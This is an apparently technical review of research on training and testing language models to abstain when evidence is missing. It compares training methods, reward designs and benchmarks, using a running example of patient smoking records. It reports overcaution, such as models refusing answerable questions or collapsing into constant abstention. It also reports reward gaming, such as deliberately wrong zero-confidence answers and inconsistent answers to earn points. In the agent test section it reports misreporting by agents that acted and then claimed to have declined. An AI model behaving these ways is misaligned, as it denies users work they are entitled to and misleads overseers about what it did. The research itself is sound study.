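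The best solution is therefore usually for the developer to add a third value or a field for the basis of the answer. This matters most for models that return only typed answers, such as those behind the Decisions API, which OpenAI released in beta in October 2026. If the format has no room for a flag, a model that can write text should follow any default given in the instructions. If there is no default, it can give its best guess when little is at stake, but it should break the format when a hidden error could hurt someone.

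### The case against abstaining

An abstention keeps an unsupported answer out of the records, but it helps patients only if someone acts on it. If the clinic invites every patient marked "yes" to a lung check and nobody follows up with the 80 marked "unknown", the 30 smokers among them miss the check, just as they would have if the model had answered "no".

Abstaining also moves work from the model to the user. At ten minutes a file, following up 80 patients takes more than 13 hours. The person who receives a referral may be less able than the model to answer, or may guess for lack of time. Whoever sets the threshold may not have to do this work. A company that is blamed for wrong answers but not for unanswered questions has a reason to undervalue its users' time.

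Many decisions can't wait for better evidence. An emergency room doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient, and a rough estimate may be more useful than none. *ClinDet-Bench* warns that excessive abstention can delay necessary treatment or lead to unnecessary tests. A model may also answer "unknown" because it failed to use evidence it has, as in the logic problems that models called undetermined although the facts settled them.

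OpenAI's 2025 guidance says that a model should typically attempt the request and mention what information would improve the result, unless a wrong assumption would have too serious consequences or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. Where possible, the model should ask questions while starting on the work. For a difficult mathematics problem, the guidance treats the reply "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, but finds only "minor issues" with a reply that reports two failed approaches and offers to keep trying.

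Most of these arguments count more against a bare refusal than against a flagged guess, which gives the user an answer to work with and shows what evidence is missing. But if 80 of 200 answers carry a flag, a busy reader may stop paying attention to the flags, including the few that matter.

The cost of a referral in the cost rule should therefore include the user's time and the chance that the referral fails. The earlier figure of 0.3 is correct only if the person always finds the answer. Suppose they find it only half the time, and the clinic otherwise has to answer "yes" or "no", whichever has the lower expected cost. For the silent patient files, a referral then costs 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.61, barely less than the 0.625 for answering "yes" without a referral. The range of probabilities in which referral is the best choice shrinks from 0.033–0.7 to about 0.067–0.4.

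## Training models to abstain in the right cases

Prompts and thresholds mostly change how readily a model declines to answer. To make models better at recognizing when evidence is missing, researchers train them on example replies or score the models' own replies and reinforce the better ones.

### Examples of "I don't know"

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with correct answers, including answers the model had no way of knowing. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that this teaches the model to guess. In their method, the model first answers every training question once. They then add "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't, and train the model on the result.

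Three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, trained to abstain, refused 87% to 99% of questions with no valid answer, such as questions about invented concepts. After ordinary fine-tuning instead, the models refused 1% to 35%. But the test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with R-Tuning on one set of factual questions, ParaRel, and tested it on another, TriviaQA. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 26%, and the published scores imply that the model declined about half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. This result contradicts the earlier claim by Zhang and colleagues that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks.

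In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B try each factual training question 256 times and replaced the training answer with "I don't know" if every try was wrong. After fine-tuning on this data, the model declined 91% of a set of school maths problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 2%. Fine-tuning without any "I don't know" examples also lowered its maths accuracy, to 16%, so the abstention examples caused only part of the drop.

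Such failures are possible because training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label. If the model fails mostly on questions with obscure names, it can learn to refuse questions with such names. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 1% of the test questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to at least 93%, although the instruction gave the model no information about the answers.

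The model was also no better at choosing which questions to answer than a rule based on other models' accuracy, so it had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the model's own successes and failures worked better than training on another model's, so the problem isn't inherent in the method.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies similar training to models that read retrieved documents. It trains them to refuse when they can't answer correctly even with the documents.

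### Rewards for three outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply's score with the average for its group. If a right answer scores +1 and everything else scores −1, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" in the same group get the same score, so training favors neither over the other. Wei and colleagues instead gave abstentions a score of 0, which ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a right one.

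The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right answers as examples | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward with two outcomes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward with three outcomes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model abstained more often than it did with the two-outcome reward. The additional abstentions replaced about 20 percentage points of wrong answers and only 4 points of right ones, so the model had learned to decline selectively. It still answered most of the maths problems that R-Tuning had made it refuse, getting 84.6% right and declining 2.7%.

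The reward for abstaining sets the confidence at which answering pays. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering is better when

p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats *a* as an adjustable setting for medical and maths questions. Wei and colleagues tried three values, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

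| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Models trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining scored best, but the score was right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If the test gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with +0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

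In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) instead varied the penalty for a wrong answer, a method they called "reinforced hesitation". A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths problems in separate runs, each with a different λ. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but right answers also fell, from about 88% to 63%. The model lost about three right answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

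A single model that let users state the penalty in the prompt would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one with penalties from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 points over that range, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. For now, developers who use this method have to choose the penalty before training.

### When a model stops answering altogether

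Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but only 10% later.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how such a collapse can happen. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a set and a 30% chance in the other half, and the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 4.5. It should answer only the easier half, which earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 per question. Answering the harder half earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 4.5 = −2.85 per question. Until the model can tell the two halves apart, answering earns −1.2 on average, so training makes it less likely to answer any question.

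The model may not recover, because the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

P(answer) × (1 − P(answer))

The training update shrinks toward zero as the model stops answering. Developers often add a term that pulls a model back toward its original behaviour, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.2 toward 0, which looks like progress. Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again.

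One condition for the collapse is that answering everything loses points on average, which happens when average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ). Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, arrive at an equivalent condition. If a right answer pays r, "I don't know" pays b, and the model's accuracy before training is p, they predict that it will keep answering when

p × r/b > 1

Qwen2.5-1.5B started with 70% accuracy on school maths, so if a right answer earns a reward of 1, "I don't know" should earn less than 0.7. Across seven set-ups, including logic and code, no run collapsed into constant abstention when starting accuracy was above the reward for abstaining. Some runs that started slightly below that level also avoided this, because accuracy improved during training before the model stopped attempting answers.

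A model whose accuracy starts below the threshold may still answer some questions after training instead of abstaining on all of them. The threshold for Wei and colleagues' reward is 50%. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B got only 39% of its attempted CRAG answers right before training, yet the trained model still answered a third of the questions.

Rewarding one answer too heavily creates the opposite error. In the code experiments, a model had to label programs "correct" or "buggy" and supply an input that exposed any bug it reported. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for proven bugs at three times the threshold, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

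The training algorithm can also change the penalty's effect. Standard GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. Che and colleagues show that if only one reply in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty. A penalty of λ = 4.5 then has the same effect as λ = 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%.

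### Rewards for accurate confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always give an answer and a confidence, and that software withhold the answer if the confidence is too low. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already developed a reward for this. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

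y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

= p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model scores highest when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. That leaves p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

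The reward needs both parts. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. The logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, is large enough to cause the same problem even when right answers are rewarded. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0.

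Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, six new tasks | Calibration error, six new tasks |
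|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty reduced accuracy by less than one point. On the new tasks, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUC rising from 0.50 to 0.68. But a calibration error of 0.21 is still large. The averages combine questions with and without the relevant paragraphs, so they don't show how much confidence falls when those paragraphs are missing.

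Results since then are mixed. Che and colleagues report that training a model to state its confidence raised its accuracy, its calibration and the share of questions it answered. Mohamadi and colleagues' models scored higher than one trained similarly to Damani's whenever errors carried a penalty. Moon tried to teach models to state their confidence by training them on examples, but in two of three runs OLMo 3 learned to state 29% confidence for nearly every answer, which doesn't help to decide which answers to withhold. The same training taught Qwen2.5-7B to give varied, useful confidence estimates.

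### Rewarding agreement between answers

An and Xu reward a model for recognising whether its answers are consistent. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups answers that have the same meaning. An answer marked "sure" earns a point if its group has at least five members, and an answer marked "unsure" earns a point if its group has fewer. Right answers and the correct format earn extra points.

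The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, trained on ParaRel. The reliability score (maximum 100) combines how well a model keeps answering the questions it could already answer correctly with how well it declines the others.

| Training | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with one uncertainty score per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
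| Semantic-confidence reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning performed best on the kind of question used in its training, and the new reward performed best on the other three kinds. When An and Xu removed the points for right answers, the model marked almost everything "unsure", because it could earn the confidence point by giving inconsistent wrong answers.

Agreement among a model's answers is a poor guide to when it should abstain if the model has a default answer. Suppose a patient file doesn't mention smoking and the model answers "no" ten times out of ten. All ten answers form one group, so the reward favours "sure". Rewarding right answers doesn't correct this. The model is rewarded for "no" if the patient doesn't smoke, and if the patient does, it never answers "yes", so training has no better answer to reinforce.

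### Training on missing and wrong images

The methods so far mostly teach a model about the limits of its knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues address missing evidence directly, by adding black and mismatched images to the training data of vision-language models. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times, with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. They train the model to answer correctly in the first case and to refuse in the other three. This stage, called "support completion", follows one that trains the model to match questions with their images.

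The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B retrained with different subsets of these examples and without the earlier stage. It shows how often each version gave an unsupported answer and how often it declined to answer a question about a valid image.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid image declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
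| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on valid images alone made unsupported answers more common. Adding black images to the training data solved the problem for black images but barely helped with wrong ones, so the ability to abstain transferred poorly to a new kind of missing evidence. General practice at refusing was also ineffective. The ability to abstain transferred much better to new subjects. When the researchers left one of the ten fields out of training, the rate of unsupported answers in that field averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for a model trained on all ten.

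The method also caused needless abstention. Over four runs of the full method with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, with individual runs between 3.5% and 25.0%. In one run with InternVL3-8B, the refusal rate reached 44.3% and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Accuracy didn't fall in every model, because some were right more often when they did answer.

In a rough calculation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B that counts every reply without an unsupported claim as declining, d′ rose from 1.3 to 3.7 for black images but fell from 2.3 to 1.7 for wrong images from the same field. The starting value for wrong images is probably too high, because some acceptable replies just described the wrong image. Even so, the model clearly learned to recognise a black image, while for similar-looking images much of the change was a greater tendency to decline.

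Developers can partly reverse that shift after training. In one run, Ahmed and colleagues made the model less likely to begin a reply with a refusal. Needless refusals fell from 29% to 10%, while unsupported answers rose from 6% to 10%.

### How later training changes abstention

A model that has learned to abstain can stop doing so after further training. In Wei and colleagues' test, the two-outcome reward nearly eliminated abstention, and in Damani and colleagues' test, rewarding only right answers worsened calibration on new tasks. *AbstentionBench* also found that training for reasoning often makes models worse at abstaining.

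Ahmed and colleagues saw the same effect when they reversed their two training stages. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to refuse first and to match questions with images second, it gave unsupported answers 51% to 58% of the time, up from 45% before any training. The order matters less in some models, and the reversed order worked better in 5 of their 15 tests.

Training on human or model preferences can also raise confidence without adding knowledge. Moon compared four open models before and after this training. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew by 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities removed most of the difference, so the training had made the models overconfident, but their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before.

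### A reward that depends on the evidence

For a model to change its answer when only the evidence changes, its training has to include the same question with and without that evidence. Otherwise, the model can do well in training by responding to the question alone.

Scoring also affects when models learn to abstain. Suppose a model sees a patient file with a note on smoking, then the same file without the note. As in the archive, "no" is right for 62.5% of files without a note. A right answer earns 1, "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer subtracts the penalty. The table shows the average combined score for the two files. In the first two columns, the grader checks answers against whether the patient actually smokes. In the last, it accepts only answers that the file supports.

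| Behaviour | True status, penalty 1 | True status, penalty 3 | File's contents, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the note, otherwise answer "no" | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always answer "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the note, otherwise answer "unknown" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a file doesn't state the status and the grader scores answers against the true status, "unknown" is the better answer only if the penalty for wrong answers is large enough. The more often the default answer is right, the larger that penalty must be, but raising it too far risks the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. Grading by what the file supports removes the need for a large penalty, because a guess earns no credit even when it is true.

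These two versions alone could teach the model that missing information always means "unknown". Training should therefore also include files from a complete source, such as a register of every smoker in the clinic, where a missing name makes "no" the right answer. The model then has to check what the source covers to earn the reward.

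## Testing behaviour under missing evidence

AbstentionBench, published in June 2025, tests whether models decline questions that have no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some questions lack a key detail, such as one about a dog's prednisone dose. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, are unclear, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers made some maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting all the text before the question.

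A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply abstained. Caveats and requests for clarification counted as abstentions, as did "I don't know". The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, though *TIAR* (2026), which reuses the judge, reports 82% agreement. Even at 88%, if the judge is wrong equally often about abstentions and answers, a model that never abstains will appear to abstain 12% of the time, and a true difference of 20 points between two models will shrink to about 15.

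Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention surprisingly fell by 24% on average after reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions. They compared two fine-tuned models with the models they came from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The chains of reasoning often included doubts that the final answers left out. Model size made almost no difference to abstention.

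That average comes from only two pairs of models, but later tests point the same way. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that performance on abstaining lagged further behind performance on answering in reasoning models than in their ordinary versions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings in a test of robot planning. Prompting a model to reason step by step is a different intervention, and it helped the models in CROWN-QA tell complete sources from partial ones.

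AbstentionBench's main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A program that always abstained would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, and found it generally high, so the models they tested weren't raising their recall by abstaining indiscriminately. *TIAR* uses F1, which combines recall and precision, but a program that always abstained could still get a substantial F1 score. It would score 62% on the sample of AbstentionBench used in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable.

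### Newer models on paired tests

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with another wrong option in its place. "I abstain from answering" was always an option. The table shows six of the models, and its last column is estimated from the published scores.

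| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer missing | Answers that were right, when it was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across the eight models. Astra had answered about 34% of the questions correctly. If it had abstained on all of these once the right option was gone, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points, but it rose by 11. Fable 5.1 had answered about 45% correctly, and its abstention rate also rose by 11 points. On questions they had previously answered correctly, both models seem to have switched to a wrong answer more often than they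 abstained.

Wilcox and colleagues report a false abstention rate of 63% for Astra. But Astra was right about 92% of the time when it did answer, so it was probably declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. Models wrote and validated the questions and no expert checked them, so some answers counted as right may be wrong. The paper's abstention F1 is also easy to exploit, because a model that always abstained would score 0.67, while the best of the eight models tested, Astra, scored 0.62.

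A paired test gives credit only if the model gets both versions of a task right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 such pairs for agents in simulated software. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a copy with one detail changed, such as a registry that contradicts a file's version date, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification instead. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

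The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and held back on 65.4% of the others. For Opus, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. The paired score therefore doesn't show whether a model errs more by acting or by holding back, though it does keep fixed strategies from scoring well. MM-UPD, an image-based test described in *Dr. No* (2026), uses the same kind of score, called "dual accuracy", and the Paired Fallback Robustness test extends it to four requests.

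### A protocol

These steps build a test for a question such as "Does this patient smoke?"

1. Write each item with a source that settles the question, then again with that evidence removed. Keep the question's wording the same. Let half of the sources support "yes" and half "no".
2. Add a version in which silence justifies a "no", such as a complete register of the clinic's smokers that doesn't list the patient. This catches models that answer "unknown" whenever they find nothing. CROWN-QA and ClosureBench both include such items.
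3. Run everything with an "unknown" option and again with only "yes" and "no".
4. Rotate the options so that each one appears equally often in each position.
5. Run everything without an instructed default, then with "If not stated, answer no", then with "If not stated, answer yes".
6. Report how often the model answers without enough evidence, split into "yes" and "no", and how often it says "unknown" needlessly. Add the share of items with every version right, and the accuracy of its answers next to the share of questions it answered.

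With three positions for "unknown" and two orders for "yes" and "no", this takes 45 prompts per item, or 4,500 for 100 items.

In the yes/no runs of step 3, neither answer is justified when the file lacks the evidence, so the tester only records the model's default answer. The runs that offer "unknown" also need a comparison, because Ling and colleagues found that when this option was added, it replaced many right answers as well as wrong ones.

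Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of question format on abstention in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They took five questions about a passage, merged all the options into one list and deleted two of the right answers. The prompt allowed the answer "none", but the list didn't include it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions whose right answers had been deleted. When the same questions appeared separately, each with "none of these" among its options, it answered 24% of them, while needless abstentions rose from 5% to 16%. Part of the change may be due to the shorter lists, which offered fewer tempting wrong answers. Abstention rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the format.

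Step 5 tests whether the model follows the default set in the prompt or its own tendency to favour one answer. When the prompt sets a default, the model should give that default for a silent file, and its answers for the other two versions should stay the same. If the model still answers "no" for silent files when the prompt sets "yes" as the default, its tendency to answer "no" doesn't come from the prompt.

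### Equal accuracy, opposite leans

Suppose two models take this test with 100 items. The table shows invented results from the runs with an "unknown" option and no instructed default.

| Source | Right answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with a note on smoking | As in the note | 96 right, 4 wrongly "no" | 90 right, 10 "unknown" |
| Same file without the note | Unknown | 60 "unknown", 40 "no" | 96 "unknown", 4 "no" |
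| Complete register without the patient | No | 96 "no", 4 "unknown" | 66 "no", 34 "unknown" |

Each model makes 48 errors in 300 answers. Model A gives 44 unjustified "no" answers and 4 needless "unknown" answers, and Model B's counts are reversed. The next table also assumes that each model gets all three versions right for 56 of the 100 items.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
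| Items with all three versions right | 56% | 56% |
| Answered when evidence was missing | 40% | 4% |
| "Unknown" when evidence was sufficient | 2% | 22% |
| Share of questions answered | 79% | 53% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 81% | 98% |
| d′, with "unknown" as the "yes" answer | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| c | +0.9 | −0.5 |

The two error rates and c show the opposite leans, but accuracy and the share of complete items do not. Recall alone would make B look better, at 96% to 60%, because it does not count B's 44 needless abstentions.

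The share of items answered completely right is still worth reporting because it exposes simple rules. Always answering "no" would be right 50% of the time, and always answering "unknown" 33%. Following the note and otherwise always giving one of these two answers, whichever it is, would be right 67% of the time. None of these four rules would get any item completely right.

The share of questions each model answers helps to show whether model B is better than model A or only more cautious. If the models report their confidence, the tester can raise A's confidence threshold for answering until A, like B, answers 53% of the questions. If 98% of those answers are right, as with B, the models differ only in how readily they answer.

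Some researchers use a single score, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), to measure how closely a model's abstentions match the cases where it should abstain. The MCC is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no correlation. Models A and B would score 0.67 and 0.70, so the MCC also doesn't show which way each model leans. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports it alongside separate accuracies for answerable and unanswerable questions.

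In real results too, two models can score almost the same when one leans towards answering and the other towards abstaining. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 models on 614 questions about reports on medical images. The usual score for this test gives full credit for a correct abstention and partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.717 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.710. But Sonnet answered 12% of the unanswerable questions and declined 13% of the answerable ones, while the figures for Maverick were 23% and 6%.

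Sinha and McDonald also checked whether additional abstentions remove bad answers. When they added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, 12 of the 13 models declined more of the answerable questions. About three quarters of the 272 answers that the models withdrew had been mostly right. The models also gave a net 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions, but most of that improvement came from one model.

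### Faults in grading

Graders sometimes count a request for clarification as a wrong answer, as *Wrong with Confidence* did at first. Written rules can prevent this. Wen and colleagues accept five kinds of abstention: saying the model can't help, disputing the question, giving several views without choosing, answering cautiously with a disclaimer, and admitting a lack of knowledge. Ignoring or reframing the question doesn't count as abstention. For a reply such as "I can't tell, but probably no", the grader should record both the abstention and the "no".

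Testing an agent requires checking its actions as well as its final message. In 2.6% of the runs where agents in Liu and colleagues' test should have held back, the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined, so a grader who read only the messages would pass it. In another 17.8%, the agent didn't take the action but never told the user, and a grader who checked only the action log would miss that. Liu and colleagues check both the messages and the log, and they count both kinds of run as failures.

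The answer key can also be wrong. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which about half the questions have no answer in the passage. When answers had to match the key exactly, Gemini scored 86.7% and Claude 85.2%. When a judge model accepted answers that expressed the same meaning in other words, Claude scored 92.8% and Gemini 91.7%.

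The judge, GPT-6 Luna, also read the passages without seeing the key. It accepted over 90% of the answers that the two models gave to supposedly unanswerable questions. If the judge was right every time, Claude answered only 0.8% of the questions without support, instead of 8.5%. The judge was far too lenient if the key was right. Nobody checked these cases by hand, so it is unclear whether the judge or the key was right. The judge never reviewed the abstentions. If some questions labelled unanswerable do have answers, the models received credit for declining to answer them.

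### Clues in the wording

A model can pass a test by recognising what unanswerable questions look like. Wagner trained a simple classifier on the words in SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, without giving it any facts. Its AUC was 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical, so their vocabulary identifies them. On CREPE, which consists of real Reddit questions with and without false assumptions, the same method reached only 0.59.

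Keeping the question identical in every version removes this clue, but the source can contain others, such as its length. Deleting a sentence makes the source shorter, and the altered maths questions in AbstentionBench are shorter than the originals. Testers can replace the deleted evidence with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, then train a classifier on word counts and text length to check whether any clue remains.

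CREPE also shows why a test needs sound questions, meaning ones without a false assumption. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model objected to 74% of the questions that had one, up from none, but also to 57% of the sound questions. Its d′, a measure of how well it separated the two kinds of question, was only about 0.5. When Wagner used a probe of the model's activations to decide which questions received the instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%, and d′ rose to about 0.9.

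### "The model does not know" and "the question cannot be answered"

A model may abstain because a question has no answer or because it can't find the answer. Arora and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench has no separate category for hard questions that do have an answer. They had trained a model to reply "I don't know" to maths problems beyond its ability, and the benchmark counts such replies as errors.

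Wagner separates whether a question is answerable from whether the model answers it correctly, which gives three groups: answerable questions the model gets right, answerable questions it gets wrong, and unanswerable questions. A test can then measure how many wrong answers the model gives, how many unanswerable questions it answers, and how many of its right answers it still gives.

One confidence threshold can't control both errors well, so Wagner required an answer to pass two thresholds, one for confidence and one for a probe's estimate that the question is answerable. With Llama 3.1 8B, this kept 12 of 16 right answers while meeting preset limits on both errors. A confidence threshold alone kept 5. The sample is tiny, but the two errors also need different remedies. A more knowledgeable model can fix a wrong answer, but it can't supply a detail the user left out.

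In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to label why they could not answer a question, as either a gap in the question or a limit of the model. If there is a gap, the model should ask the user about it, while a limit calls for a tool or a stronger model. On maths problems, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version, but it never correctly attributed a failure to itself, so it scored 0 for recognising its own limits, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version.

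The protocol partly separates a model's failure to use evidence from its failure to handle missing evidence. If a model can't answer from a file that contains the note, its reply to the file without the note reveals little about how it handles missing evidence. Testers can report results separately for the items that each model gets right with the note.

### Matching the test to the system

Tests of systems that search for documents need to vary what the search returns. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,775 questions about images. The 20 models tested usually answered instead of declining when the retrieved material was noisy or misleading. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured the opposite error, declining to answer when the documents were sufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 made this error on 26% of the questions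 and GPT-5 on 6.5%.

| Test | Most similar deployed system | Main difference from real use |
|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | General chat assistant | Mixes many causes of abstention |
| Wilcox and colleagues | Software that picks from a fixed list | Exam-style questions |
| Sinha and McDonald | Assistant that reads medical records | One short report per question |
| CROWN-QA and ClosureBench | Software that checks registers and permissions | Mostly template text |
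| Moratelli and colleagues, *LIT-RAGBench* | Assistant that searches for documents | Prepared search results |
| Liu and colleagues | Agent that can change files or send payments | Simulated tools |
| *The Yes-Man Syndrome* | Robot that plans tasks from images | Scores plans for set tasks |

Which model is better depends on the mix of cases in the real system. For the 80 files in the patient archive that don't mention smoking, Model A would give about 32 unsupported "no" answers and Model B about 3. If the task were to check 1,000 non-smokers against a complete register, Model A would needlessly refer about 40 of them to a person and Model B about 340.
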